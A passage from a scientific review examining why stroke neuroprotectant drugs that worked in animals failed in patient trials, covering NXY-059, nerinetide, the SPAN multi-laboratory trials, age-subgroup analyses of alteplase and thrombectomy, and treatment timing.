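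None of the five treatments passed the threshold for success, though all had worked in single-laboratory pilot studies. The American Heart Association's *#ISC26 Closing Main Event reports on SPAN2, I-ACQUIRE, LAIS, LUMOSA, CONCERN, MeVO* (2026) gives the results from a conference in February 2026. The last treatment left in the trial, GSK2256294, which blocks the enzyme soluble epoxide hydrolase, fell short after stage 4. Patrick Lyden, who leads the network, said at the conference that SPAN may have prevented more failed trials in patients.

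He may be right, but the overall result cannot show why the treatments failed, and the conference report gives no results by kind of animal. If the treatments did nothing even in the young mice, the pilot studies were misleading and the animals' age does little to explain the failure. If they worked in young mice and failed in the other three groups, that would be the best evidence so far that tests in healthy animals mislead drug developers.

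It also leaves unclear whether the second trial included uric acid. The American Heart Association lists it among the five treatments, but Lyden and colleagues' earlier abstract instead lists GSK2256098, which blocks a different enzyme. The abstract's list is more likely to be correct, because the researchers wrote it themselves and were describing a stage they had already finished. If the network did retest uric acid, however, the only treatment to succeed in the first trial failed in the second.

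## Drugs that met the recommendations and then went to patients

If STAIR's advice helps, drugs tested as it recommends should succeed in patients more often than other drugs. Too few such drugs have reached large trials to tell whether they do. The best-known example, NXY-059, failed, and reviewers still disagree about whether it had met the recommendations.

### NXY-059 in animals

NXY-059 traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells and build up when blood returns to starved tissue. It protected rodents and marmosets, a kind of small monkey (Shirley, Ord and Work, 2014, *Oxidative Stress and the Use of Antioxidants in Stroke*). A 2008 meta-analysis, *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, found that it reduced infarct volume by 43% on average, well above the 31% that McCann and Lawrence found across all treatments.

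Much of this evidence was weak. Only two of the nine publications in the meta-analysis reported randomising the animals, concealing the allocation and measuring the results blind, and the others gave larger estimates of the benefit. Minnerup, Sutherland and colleagues (2012) report in *Neuroprotection for Stroke* that only 9% of studies measured blood flow to confirm that the artery was blocked. Noll, Sherafat and colleagues (2024) add in *The case for neuregulin-1 as a clinical treatment for stroke* that about half the animals in the first rodent studies had no stroke, but researchers still counted them as protected.

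Failed surgery of this kind can look like a drug effect. Suppose a successful blockage always produces an infarct of 200 cubic millimetres and the drug does nothing. If the surgery fails in three of ten control rats and five of ten treated rats, the average infarct is 140 in the controls and 100 in the treated group, an apparent reduction of 29%. Measuring blood flow during the operation would show which surgeries had failed.

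The marmoset results were also less impressive than they first seemed. According to Noll and colleagues, marmosets that received the drug five minutes after the artery closed had a 28% reduction in infarct size that was not statistically significant, although their neurological function improved.

In *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, Bath, Gray and colleagues later collected results for individual animals from the researchers and from AstraZeneca, the drug's developer. They concluded that NXY-059 did protect animals, though bias may have exaggerated the benefit. They also concluded that results in young, healthy male animals predict results in patients poorly.

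### One positive trial, then a larger neutral one

The first large trial, SAINT I, enrolled 1,722 patients and seemed to show that NXY-059 worked. *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* (Yperzeele, Shoamanesh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the odds of a better result on the modified Rankin scale, which grades disability from none to death, were 1.20 times as high with the drug as with placebo (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.42). The drug did not improve scores on scales of neurological symptoms or everyday tasks such as washing and dressing.

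SAINT II enrolled nearly twice as many patients as SAINT I and found no benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.94 (0.83 to 1.06). If the true ratio had been 1.20, a trial that precise would have had about an 83% chance of finding a significant benefit. Weighting the two trials by their precision gives a combined ratio of about 1.02 (0.92 to 1.13), so any real benefit was probably small.

### Did NXY-059 meet the recommendations?

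Minnerup and colleagues write that NXY-059 fulfilled all the STAIR criteria, although their abstract has "nearly all". Radermacher, Wingler and colleagues (2012), in *The 1027th target candidate in stroke*, say it fulfilled all the major ones. Both reviews appeared after the 2009 update, and neither group says which version of STAIR it used. The claim is plausible only for the 1999 version, because the 2009 version recommends testing in aged animals and nobody had done that with NXY-059.

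McCann and Lawrence quote the 2009 wording when they point out that the drug did little or nothing in hypertensive animals. Noll and colleagues also argue that the drug fell short, but they use a list that combines the two versions. The table lists the two versions separately.

| What STAIR asked for | Version | NXY-059's record |
|---|---|---|
| A second species | 1999 | Rodents and marmosets |
| Benefit in at least two laboratories | 1999 | Yes, but one academic laboratory did most of the work |
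| Randomised and blinded studies | 1999 | Some were, but most publications did not report all the precautions |
| A clinically useful time window | 1999 | Worked up to 4 hours after onset, while the trials allowed 6 |
| Better function, both early and after one to four weeks | 1999 | Early improvement in rodents had faded by 48 hours |
| Monitoring of blood flow | 2009 | 9% of studies |
| Aged animals | 2009 | None |
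| Hypertensive animals | 2009 | Little or no effect |
| Animals with diabetes or other diseases | 2009 | None |

NXY-059 met most of STAIR's 1999 recommendations if one study is enough to satisfy each of them. But a drug can pass on that basis even if most of its experiments were poor. In *A critical appraisal of the NXY-059 neuroprotection studies for acute stroke*, Savitz (2007) called for more rigorous animal testing, which is a fairer response to the drug's failure than giving up on the recommendations.

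The time window matters less than the table may suggest. The average delay before treatment in the SAINT trials was just under four hours, which means many patients began treatment within the period in which the drug had worked in animals.

The failure of NXY-059 is therefore not evidence that testing in aged and ill animals is useless, because the drug never passed such tests. If anything, the result in hypertensive animals was a correct warning, since most SAINT patients had hypertension. But NXY-059 is only one drug, and the poor quality of the other experiments could explain its failure equally well.

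### Other drugs with long animal records

According to Minnerup and colleagues, two other failed drugs, erythropoietin (EPO) and G-CSF, had also met nearly all of STAIR's recommendations. Both are natural proteins that stimulate blood cell production. Meta-analyses of animal studies found that both reduced infarct volume and improved function. But in a trial of 522 patients, EPO missed its targets, and more patients died with EPO than without it. A trial of G-CSF in 328 patients, treated within nine hours, found no benefit.

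EPO's harm to patients shows a limit of any animal test. Minnerup and colleagues suggest that the extra deaths may reflect side effects specific to humans. Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, mention particular concern about combining EPO with clot-dissolving drugs. Tests in old rats would probably not have revealed a side effect that occurs only in people, but an experiment combining EPO with alteplase might have shown a dangerous interaction.

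Drugs with less complete testing failed too. Citicoline reduced infarct volume by an average of 27.8% across 14 animal studies, none of which used aged, female or ill animals, according to Noll and colleagues. A trial of 2,298 patients then found no benefit. Defenders of STAIR would predict this failure, but it only weakly supports their view because nearly all neuroprotectants have failed.

Tirilazad, which also blocks damage from free radicals, had an even larger record of animal studies. Haupt and colleagues count more than 18 studies with 544 animals, in which it reduced infarcts by 29% on average. A later review of all its human trials found that it made patients worse. Shirley and colleagues report that women break tirilazad down up to 60% more efficiently than men, so many women may have received too little. Another trial tested higher doses, but its sponsor stopped it early because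 of safety questions in a parallel study.

### Nerinetide

Nerinetide had a stronger primate record than NXY-059. Neurons that lose their blood supply release too much of the chemical messenger glutamate, which overstimulates other neurons through their NMDA receptors. Nerinetide, a short chain of amino acids, separates these receptors from PSD-95, a protein that helps pass on the harmful signal. This is meant to stop the damage without blocking the receptors' normal function.

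Nerinetide reduced infarcts and restored movement in rats and mice, whether the blockage was temporary or permanent. It also reduced infarcts in macaques, whose brains are folded like ours. In a separate experiment, researchers injected macaques with tiny polystyrene beads to cause many very small strokes, and nerinetide reduced the number and volume of these strokes.

The bead experiment resembled ENACT, the drug's first trial against stroke-like injury in people. Patients in ENACT were having a bulging brain artery repaired from inside the vessel, a procedure that often causes small strokes. Noll and colleagues report that treated patients had fewer of these strokes, but that the volume of damage did not change. The animal result thus partly carried over to patients whose injury was similar to the animals'. Gao and colleagues caution that one cannot predict from ENACT how the drug would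 affect a large stroke that begins without warning.

Three larger trials tested that.

**ESCAPE-NA1** enrolled 1,105 patients who were about to have a thrombectomy. After 90 days, 61.4% of those given nerinetide could live independently, compared with 59.2% of those given placebo, but the difference was not significant. Among the 446 patients who had not received alteplase, the figures were 59.3% and 49.8%. A plausible reason is that alteplase activates plasmin, an enzyme that breaks down clots and seems to break down nerinetide too. Patients given alteplase had less nerinetide in their blood.

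Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025), in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, were wary of the explanation. The test of whether alteplase changed nerinetide's effect gave p = 0.033, but the investigators had examined 11 subgroups, so a strict correction would require p < 0.0045.

ESCAPE-NEXT tested the explanation in 850 patients who had not received a clot-dissolving drug. The trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one in the earlier subgroup, if that benefit was real. But about 45% of treated patients could live independently, compared with 46% of the others.

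**FRONTIER** tested earlier treatment. Paramedics gave the drug or placebo to 532 people with suspected stroke within three hours of the first symptoms. On the trial's main measure, 57% of one group and 58% of the other had a good outcome. Some participants turned out to have a brain haemorrhage, or no stroke at all, which would have diluted any benefit. Gao and colleagues give the published result, which is neutral. Bath, Howard and Hacke wrote that FRONTIER appeared positive, but they had only a conference report.

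Nerinetide still looks promising in one subgroup. Across the three trials, 690 patients had an ischaemic stroke, received treatment within three hours and had their blood flow restored. Their odds of a good outcome were 1.48 times as high with nerinetide as without it. But this analysis came after the trials had failed. Bath, Howard and Hacke describe five cases in which researchers ran a second stroke trial to follow up a promising subgroup from a neutral one. None of the second trials is known to have succeeded, and one was never published.

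It is unclear how well nerinetide's animal testing followed STAIR. The testing went further than most drugs' in its choice of species, but Noll and colleagues' account of it mentions no aged or hypertensive animals. Bath, Howard and Hacke point out that nobody has published a formal meta-analysis of the testing, so the quality of the experiments is uncertain. The drug's failure mainly counts against the idea that success in monkeys makes success in patients likely.

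### Uric acid went to patients first

Uric acid, the only treatment to pass SPAN's first trial, had already failed to show a clear benefit in URICO-ICTUS, where adding it to alteplase did not significantly increase the number of patients with an excellent recovery. The animal evidence before SPAN was poor. Bath, Howard and Hacke cite a systematic review that found uric acid reduced infarct size in rats, but also found that many of the studies were low quality and saw signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished.

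We therefore can't judge from URICO-ICTUS whether SPAN's kind of testing predicts success, though the trial's result does not rule out the small benefit that SPAN found. The investigators afterwards looked at 45 patients who had undergone thrombectomy, and uric acid seemed to help them.

Bath, Howard and Hacke report that a new American trial in thrombectomy patients is planned, partly because of that subgroup. Their warning about subgroups applies to this one, but the case for the trial also rests on SPAN, which imitated thrombectomy. They suggest that a positive result would be a first validation of SPAN's approach. It would be the first success for a drug that had already been tested in ageing, obese and hypertensive animals at several laboratories, but one drug could succeed for many reasons other than how it was tested in animals.

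### Recent trials that were positive

Gao and colleagues describe five positive drug trials, all in China. These make the usual statement that every neuroprotectant has failed out of date, at least if we go by the main results of individual trials.

| Trial | Drug | Patients | Latest start of treatment | Good outcome, drug / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Edaravone dexborneol | 1,165 | 48 hours | 67.2% / 59.0% |
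| TASTE-SL | Edaravone dexborneol, under the tongue | 914 | 48 hours | 64.4% / 54.7% |
| TASTE-2 | Edaravone dexborneol, before thrombectomy | 1,362 | 24 hours | 55.0% / 49.6% |
| BAST | Butylphthalide | 1,216 | 6 hours | 56.7% / 44.0% |
| EMPHASIS | Minocycline | 1,724 | 72 hours | 52.6% / 47.4% |

The trials define a good outcome differently, so the percentages cannot be compared between rows. Control patients in TASTE received edaravone alone, so that trial measured the effect of adding dexborneol.

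Chance is unlikely to explain the BAST result, because the difference is more than four times its standard error. Chance could still explain the TASTE-2 result, which only just reached significance. BAST still warrants some caution because its investigators changed the main outcome early in the trial. Gao and colleagues want trials in other countries before anyone generalises from these results, and the 2026 American guideline still does not recommend neuroprotectants as routine treatment.

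Laboratories did at least some testing of minocycline in aged or ill animals first. It protected old mice in Hoda and colleagues' study, but those mice received it immediately, whereas EMPHASIS patients could start up to three days later. Minocycline's record in patients is also mixed. Noll and colleagues report that an earlier trial at several hospitals stopped because success had become very unlikely.

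It is unclear whether anyone tested edaravone dexborneol or butylphthalide in old and ill animals before the trials. Animal results for edaravone itself conflict. Minnerup and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it made strokes worse in rodents, while Shirley and colleagues cite several rodent experiments in which it made infarcts smaller. Japan had approved it for stroke in 2001. If edaravone dexborneol works and laboratories had tested it only in young, healthy animals, then a drug can succeed without being tested in old and ill ones, though such tests could still make success more likely.

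### Did the best-tested drugs go to patients?

Most drugs that reached patients were not chosen by a careful comparison of animal results. In 2006, seven years before their review of hypertension, O'Collins and colleagues published a survey of 1,026 candidate stroke treatments. Radermacher and colleagues report that 114 of them had reached patients, 42% of these before anyone had reported the animal results. (A company may have had results it had not published.)

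The 114 drugs improved results by an average of 31.3% in animals with a blocked brain artery, compared with 24.4% for the other 912. The difference was not statistically significant. Laboratories had also followed much more of STAIR's advice for some drugs than for others.

These figures weaken the common argument that more than a hundred failures show animal tests are useless for choosing drugs. Many companies never used them for that. If a company starts a human trial before the animal results are available, the trial's failure is weak evidence of how well those results would have predicted the outcome.

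Yperzeele and colleagues write that every trial that followed STAIR's suggestions found no benefit. But the suggestions they list concern human trials and the choice of drug, such as using brain scans to select patients or adding a clot-dissolving drug. The list does not include testing in aged or hypertensive animals.

### Why counting successes cannot settle it yet

Only about 6% of the phase 3 trials that Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues found were positive. Suppose that following STAIR's advice fully would raise a drug's chance of success to 20%. This would be a great improvement, but a comparison of trials would have trouble detecting it. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each group is roughly:

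n ≈ 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.06 and 0.20, this gives:

8 × (0.056 + 0.160) ÷ 0.14² ≈ 88

By a slightly more exact formula, the comparison would need about 90 trials of well-tested drugs and 90 of other drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues found 50 phase 3 trials in all. Several trials of one drug, such as the three of nerinetide, also provide less information than trials of different drugs, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

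Minnerup and colleagues describe three drugs as well tested: NXY-059, EPO and G-CSF. If following STAIR's advice made no difference and each drug had a 6% chance of success, the chance that all three would fail was 83%. If the advice raised each drug's chance of success to 20%, all three would still fail 51% of the time (0.8³). Three failures are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely in the first case as in the second. It would take 14 failures in a row to make a 20% success rate implausible by the usual 5% standard.

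The three failures count against a very large benefit from good animal testing. If such testing gave each drug a 50% chance of working in patients, all three would fail only one time in eight. A comparison with about 13 trials in each group could detect a benefit that large.

The planned uric acid trial would add little evidence by itself. On the same assumptions, a positive result would be about 3.3 times as likely if SPAN's kind of testing raises the chance of success from 6% to 20% as if it has no effect. A failure would barely change the odds, because failure is the more likely result either way.

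Even 180 trials would not show that the animal testing caused any difference in results. A company that can afford to test a drug in old, hypertensive animals of both sexes can probably also afford a larger and better-run human trial. Laboratories keep testing drugs that have already done well, so a drug with a long animal record may have been better to begin with. Well-tested drugs may also be newer, and so tested in patients after thrombectomy had improved outcomes in the control group. The first two differences would make STAIR's advice look more useful than it is, while the third could make it look less useful.

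If a drug fails in old or ill animals, it may never reach patients, and then nobody can observe whether following the recommendations prevented a wasted trial or ruled out a useful drug.

Laboratories could avoid this difficulty by testing drugs whose results in patients are already known. They could give old, hypertensive animals NXY-059, citicoline and nerinetide, and also butylphthalide or edaravone dexborneol if trials outside China confirm that these work. If these animals responded only to the drugs that succeeded in patients, while young, healthy animals also responded to the ones that failed, that would be direct evidence for STAIR's advice. This experiment would also require far fewer patients than another hundred trials.

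## Whether age and other diseases change treatment effects in patients

Finished trials in patients can also help test the idea that stroke drugs failed because the patients were old and ill. If so, a drug should have done more for the younger and healthier patients in its trial than for the others. Researchers can check this with an interaction test, which estimates whether the drug's effects in two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

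Age and other diseases would have to reduce a drug's benefit greatly to explain a failed trial. But few trial patients resemble young, healthy animals. McCann and Lawrence note that most stroke patients have at least one other disease, and the "younger" half of a typical trial is mostly people in their fifties and sixties. If a drug stops working by middle age, a trial could find no benefit in either half.

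### The trials that failed

The two SAINT trials of NXY-059 provide the largest test. Diener and colleagues planned subgroup analyses of both trials in advance and found no sign that the drug worked in any subgroup. Their abstract reports this without naming the subgroups or giving interaction tests. *Additional Outcomes and Subgroup Analyses of NXY-059 for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Lees, Davalos and colleagues, 2006) examined subgroups in SAINT I alone, which had about a third of the two trials' patients.

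Even with 5,028 patients, the pooled SAINT trials could easily have missed a modest benefit in the healthier ones, though they could have revealed a large one if the researchers looked for it. If 23% of the patients had normal blood pressure, as in SAINT II, the margin of error for that group would be about twice as wide as for the whole. Suppose NXY-059 did nothing in hypertensive patients but multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 1.20 in the others. The trials would then have had only about a 39% chance of finding a significant benefit in the group with normal blood pressure. If the drug multiplied those patients' odds by 1.50, the chance would have been about 96%.

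There is less evidence about whether age and illness changed the effects of other failed drugs. Gao and colleagues give only overall results for the large trials of citicoline and albumin. The albumin trial stopped after 841 patients, when 44% of each group had reached its main outcome. Fluid on the lungs was much more common with albumin, so illness could also matter in another way, since a drug might protect the brain equally well in everyone but do more harm to patients with weak hearts. The second large trial of piracetam, a drug that imitates a calming chemical messenger, was never published, so outsiders cannot check whether the drug's effect varied by age or illness.

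Bath and colleagues describe five retested subgroups, none of them defined by age, hypertension or diabetes. Trials typically include age among their subgroups, and a company whose drug had clearly worked in younger patients would have had good reason to test it again in them. This is indirect evidence that such results are rare, but it is weak because the reviewers picked the five as examples and did not search systematically.

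### Alteplase and thrombectomy in people over 80

Treatments that work in patients allow a better test of whether age matters, because they have a benefit that old age could reduce. *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity on the effects of intravenous thrombolysis* (Emberson, Lees and colleagues, 2014) pooled the individual records of 6,756 patients from nine trials. *Endovascular thrombectomy after large-vessel ischaemic stroke* (Goyal, Menon and colleagues, 2016) did the same for 1,287 patients from five thrombectomy trials.

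| Treatment | Age | Patients | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteplase | 80 or under | 5,027 | 1.25 (1.10 to 1.42) |
| Alteplase | Over 80 | 1,729 | 1.56 (1.17 to 2.08) |
| Thrombectomy | 18 to 79 | 1,080 | 2.44 (1.70 to 3.50) |
| Thrombectomy | 80 or over | 198 | 3.68 (1.95 to 6.92) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the treatment. For alteplase it refers to the odds of having no significant disability after three to six months, and for thrombectomy to the odds of being less disabled after 90 days, so the ratios for the two treatments can't be compared directly.

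Both treatments worked in people over 80, and neither seemed less effective than in younger patients. The apparently larger benefits in older patients could easily be chance, since the interaction tests gave p = 0.53 for alteplase and p = 0.07 for thrombectomy. The odds ratio for alteplase in the over-80s is between about 0.9 and 1.7 times the ratio in younger patients, based on the published intervals. That range allows a small loss of benefit, but not the near-total loss needed to explain a failed drug. Among thrombectomy patients, the evidence of benefit was weakest in the youngest, aged 18 to 49 (odds ratio 1.36, interval 0.75 to 2.46), but there were only 158 of them.

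The early trials of alteplase mostly left out people over 80, and *Management of Acute Stroke in the Older Person* recounts that the first licence therefore did too. In the later IST-3 trial of 3,035 patients, just over half of them older than 80, alteplase benefited patients over 80 more than younger ones (p = 0.029). Timing may explain some of that difference, since Emberson and colleagues found that the IST-3 patients treated soonest after their strokes also tended to be older.

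IST-3 supplied 1,617 of the 1,729 patients over 80 in the alteplase analysis, so the evidence for that age group comes almost entirely from one trial. Patients and doctors in that trial knew who had received the drug, which could have exaggerated its benefit, though not obviously more in the old than in the young.

#### Results by delay

The same analyses tested whether treatment has to start sooner in older patients. The table gives odds ratios for alteplase.

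| Time from onset to alteplase | All ages | 80 or under | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 1.75 (1.35 to 2.27) | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.26) | 1.86 (1.11 to 3.13) |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 1.26 (1.05 to 1.51) | 1.26 (1.04 to 1.54) | 1.36 (0.87 to 2.14) |
| More than 4.5 hours | 1.15 (0.95 to 1.40) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.55 (0.90 to 2.65) |

Delaying treatment clearly reduced the benefit of alteplase (p = 0.016). Emberson and colleagues estimated that the benefit disappears at 6.3 hours, with an interval of 5.0 to 13.8 hours. They found no sign that it disappears sooner in older patients. If anything, alteplase seemed to help after longer delays in patients over 80 (p = 0.08).

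The odds ratio for thrombectomy was 2.66 in patients who entered the trial within five hours of stroke onset and 1.76 in those who entered later, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.10). *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* reports that the benefit was no longer statistically significant after 7.3 hours. *Mechanical thrombectomy in nonagenarians* reports that a pooled analysis of later treatment again found no difference by age.

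### Worse outcomes are not smaller benefits

Old patients did much worse than younger ones with or without treatment. In the alteplase trials, 33.9% of untreated patients aged 80 or under had no significant disability at the end, compared with 13.2% of those over 80. Alteplase raised these figures to 39.4% and 17.6%, which is about 5.5 more good outcomes per 100 younger patients treated and 4.4 more per 100 older ones. By this measure, older patients got most of the benefit that younger ones did, and as an odds ratio their benefit was larger.

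Studies without an untreated group often blur the distinction between worse outcomes and a smaller benefit from treatment. *Is endovascular treatment still good for acute ischemic stroke in the elderly?* pooled observational studies and found that elderly patients recovered less often and died more often after thrombectomy than younger patients. This can't show that thrombectomy helps elderly patients less, because they also do worse without it. But the review also found that doctors reopened the artery less often in elderly patients, which could reduce the benefit.

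Goyal and colleagues write that 45% of patients over 80 died after thrombectomy and 28% without it, but their adjusted rate ratio of 0.60 means fewer deaths with treatment. The percentages were probably swapped by mistake. *Safety and Efficacy of Solitaire Stent Thrombectomy*, which pooled four trials of one device, also found that thrombectomy reduced deaths in this age group, by 20 percentage points.

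### How far this carries over to neuroprotectants

Treatments that reopen an artery act on the clot, while a neuroprotectant has to act on a process inside the brain. That process may change with age, as PD-L1 seemed to in old mice, so alteplase could work equally well at 60 and 85 even if a particular neuroprotectant did not.

But reopening the artery only helps if some of the penumbra is still alive. *Functional Outcomes at 90 Days in Octogenarians Undergoing Thrombectomy* suggests that old patients may fare worse partly because their penumbra dies sooner. If it usually died before treatment could begin, alteplase and thrombectomy would fail in them too. The results in patients over 80 are good evidence that it doesn't usually die that early, at least in patients like those in the trials.

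The thrombectomy trials are weaker evidence on this point than the alteplase trials, because most of them excluded patients whose first scan already showed a large infarct. This criterion would often have excluded old patients who had lost their penumbra early.

Old people in trials also tend to be fitter than other old people with strokes. All five of Goyal and colleagues' trials excluded patients with substantial disability before the stroke, and two of the four Solitaire trials had an upper age limit. Dunphy (2022) points out that people aged 80 or over have about a third of all ischaemic strokes but made up only 15.4% of patients in the pooled thrombectomy trials.

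Whether age and other diseases change a treatment's effect matters a great deal to a doctor treating a frail 88-year-old, but less for explaining why neuroprotectants failed. The patients in the failed trials were not especially old. Their mean age in SAINT II was 69, close to the median of 68 in the thrombectomy trials.

The two sets of patients differed more in their other diseases. About 57% of the thrombectomy patients had hypertension, compared with 77% in the SAINT trials, and 13% had diabetes, compared with 23%. Neither pooled analysis reported whether hypertension or diabetes changed the treatment's effect. Emberson and colleagues left blood pressure for later work, although 4,068 of their patients had a history of hypertension. This gap is unfortunate because the animal evidence for a loss of benefit is much stronger for hypertension than for age.

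### Promising subgroups that failed a second test

A result that favoured younger or healthier patients in one neutral trial would also not settle whether age and other diseases change treatment effects. The table shows four of the five subgroups that Bath and colleagues describe, leaving out nerinetide without alteplase. Odds ratios here are for a poor outcome, so a number below 1 favours the treatment.

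| Treatment | Promising subgroup | Result in the subgroup | Result of the second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clomethiazole | Severe strokes, 546 patients | 0.62 (0.43 to 0.88) | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | Treated within 6 hours, 271 patients | 0.51 (0.32 to 0.80) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Surgery for brain haemorrhage | Bleeding near the surface, 517 patients | 0.69 (0.47 to 1.01) | 0.86 (0.62 to 1.20) |
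| Piracetam | Treated within 7 hours, 452 patients | Slightly better scores (p = 0.07) | Never published |

In the first two rows, a large apparent benefit turned into a result that leaned towards harm. Glyceryl trinitrate, which lowers blood pressure, had looked especially promising. A small earlier trial and a pooled analysis of five trials also supported early treatment, and it is plausible that a stroke treatment works best when given early. But the first large trial had tested 15 subgroups. If the drug's effect was the same in all of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant interaction would be:

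1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

The piracetam investigators had planned to compare patients treated within six hours of their stroke with those treated later. That comparison showed no benefit, but they found a possible one when they moved the cutoff to seven hours. Clomethiazole's developers also changed their definition of a severe stroke between the two trials. A researcher could adjust an age limit just as easily, by trying 60, 65, 70 and 75 and reporting whichever looked best.

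Surgery may be an exception. Bath and colleagues combined the patients from both trials who had bleeding near the brain's surface and found an odds ratio of 0.78, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.00. The second trial was smaller than the first, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

Real differences between subgroups are also easy to miss. If a trial divides its patients into two equal subgroups, the margin of error for the difference between them is twice the margin for the overall effect. The trial would therefore need four times as many patients to detect a difference as large as the overall effect it was designed to find.

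Pooling trials reduces this problem, and Yperzeele and colleagues find that subgroup results from pooled data have a better record. A pooled analysis suggested that alteplase worked up to 4.5 hours after onset, and a new trial of 821 patients treated between 3 and 4.5 hours confirmed it. This is one reason to trust the age results for alteplase more than a striking subgroup result from a single neutral trial.

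### What remains of the explanation

Evidence from patients makes it unlikely that old age alone caused most of the failures. Stroke patients over 80 can still benefit from treatment given hours after onset, so their brains are not generally beyond saving by then. For age alone to explain most of the failures, it would have to interfere with neuroprotectants in particular. It may do so with some drugs, but the failed ones acted on many different processes, and age would have had to block nearly all of them.

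The case against hypertension and diabetes as causes of the failures is much weaker, because hardly anyone has reported whether treatments that work have different effects in patients with and without these conditions. The alteplase researchers could check this with data they already have. For the failed drugs, researchers could pool individual patient records from many neutral trials and compare each drug's effect in patients with and without hypertension, using definitions fixed in advance. If several drugs had helped only the patients with normal blood pressure, that would be much better evidence that hypertension explains the failures than the failures themselves are.

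## Treatment timing: minutes in animals, hours in patients

Patients over 80 seem to benefit from alteplase about as much as younger ones do, but at any age the benefit shrinks as treatment is delayed. There is therefore stronger evidence in patients that delay reduces the benefit than that old age does. Treatment delay is also one of the largest differences between animal experiments and human trials.

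A neuroprotectant can save only tissue that is still alive, and the penumbra shrinks while the artery stays shut. Yao and Nabika (2012), in *Standards and pitfalls of focal ischemia models in spontaneously hypertensive rats*, write that in one kind of hypertensive rat, infarcts were about half as large when the artery reopened after one hour as when it never reopened. Reopening it after two hours did not make them any smaller.

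Even a 20-minute delay may matter in patients. *Predictive Utility of Cerebral Blood Flow Transients in Experimental Stroke* cites a study of mobile stroke units, ambulances that can give clot-dissolving drugs on the spot. Patients for whom one was sent got the drug about 20 minutes sooner and had less disability three months later, after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

### How an experiment measures the time window

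According to *Rodent models of focal cerebral ischemia* (Braeuninger and Kleinschnitz, 2009), the time window in which a treatment still works varies with the species, the drug, the temperature and the collateral blood vessels.

In *Neuroprotective Effects of Isosteviol Sodium Injection on Acute Focal Cerebral Ischemia*, researchers measured the window of one drug in rats. They blocked an artery, reopened it, and gave separate groups the same dose immediately or two, four or six hours later. Compared with untreated rats, infarcts were 35% smaller with treatment at two hours, 25% smaller at four hours and 1% smaller at six. The window therefore closed between four and six hours after the artery reopened. (Counted from the start of the stroke, it was longer by the length of the blockage.)

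The measured treatment window also depends on the size of the experiment. If a drug still shrinks infarcts by 10% at six hours, a laboratory with eight rats per group will probably miss the effect and underestimate the window.

### When animals and patients get the drug

The median delay in animal studies was ten minutes, but the timing varied widely. *Efficacy of bumetanide in animal models of ischemic stroke* found 13 studies of bumetanide. Two gave the drug before the stroke, ten afterwards and one at both times. *Significance of Complement System in Ischemic Stroke* describes six experiments with drugs that block complement, a group of immune proteins in the blood. In all six, the animals were treated between a few moments and 24 hours before the stroke. The drugs reduced infarcts in adult rats and mice but not in newborn rats or baboons, so even treatment before the stroke did not guarantee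 success.

SPAN's researchers waited longer than most to start treatment. In *Multicenter SPAN Trial of Fasudil in Ischemic Stroke*, they gave the first dose 55 minutes into a 60-minute blockage. *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke* describes the network's newer clot model, in which rodents get a clot-dissolving drug after two hours and then the trial drug.

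Patients have usually waited much longer for treatment. *How to Pick a Neuroprotective Drug in Stroke Without Losing Your Mind?* reports that almost all phase 2 and phase 3 trials up to 2013 enrolled patients four hours or more after onset. Some patients must have waited less than that, because the average delay in SAINT II was 3 hours 47 minutes. Delays in some trials were far longer, with a median of 7.4 hours in IMAGES, which tested magnesium in more than 2,000 patients.

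An hour's delay in treatment probably harms a rat more than a person, though. *Differences in ischemic lesion evolution in different rat strains* found that the damaged area grew rapidly in the first two hours after a permanent blockage. *Temporal Evolution of Ischemic Lesions in Nonhuman Primates* found that scans of macaques still showed a penumbra at six hours. González, Hakimelahi and colleagues (2010) found in *Stability of large diffusion/perfusion mismatch in anterior circulation strokes* that the penumbra could remain stable for at least four hours in people with a blocked large artery. They studied only 14 patients and chose them because their first scan showed a penumbra, which would have excluded anyone who had already lost it.

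Comparing clock times therefore exaggerates the mismatch, but adjusting for the difference between species doesn't remove it. If one hour in a rat corresponded to three in a human, treating a rat ten minutes after a stroke would be like treating a patient after half an hour, which hardly any trial has managed.

### Is there anything left to protect after the artery reopens?

Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues found that infarcts barely grow in most patients after a successful thrombectomy, whereas neuroprotectants in rodents seem to work by preventing this late growth. This difference would be a more fundamental problem than late treatment.

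The comparison used rodent studies with a first scan after the artery reopened, no more than six hours into the stroke, and a second scan one or two days later. The human scans came from 107 patients treated in Bern between 2012 and 2017. The table gives the median growth between scans.

| Subjects | Untreated | With a neuroprotectant |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents, blocked for 30–60 minutes | 48% | −16% |
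| Rodents, blocked for 90–95 minutes | 76% | 32% |
| Rodents, blocked for 2 hours or more | 89% | 21% |
| Rodents, blocked permanently | 68% | 42% |
| Patients, artery reopened | 2% | – |
| Patients, reopening failed | 148% | – |

Anatomy could explain why rodents fare worse after a blocked artery reopens. Only about 10% of mice in the most common laboratory strain have a complete circle of Willis, the ring of arteries at the base of the brain through which blood can bypass a blockage. White matter, the tissue that connects brain regions, also makes up about 60% of a human brain but only 10% of a mouse's, and it may die at a different rate from grey matter.

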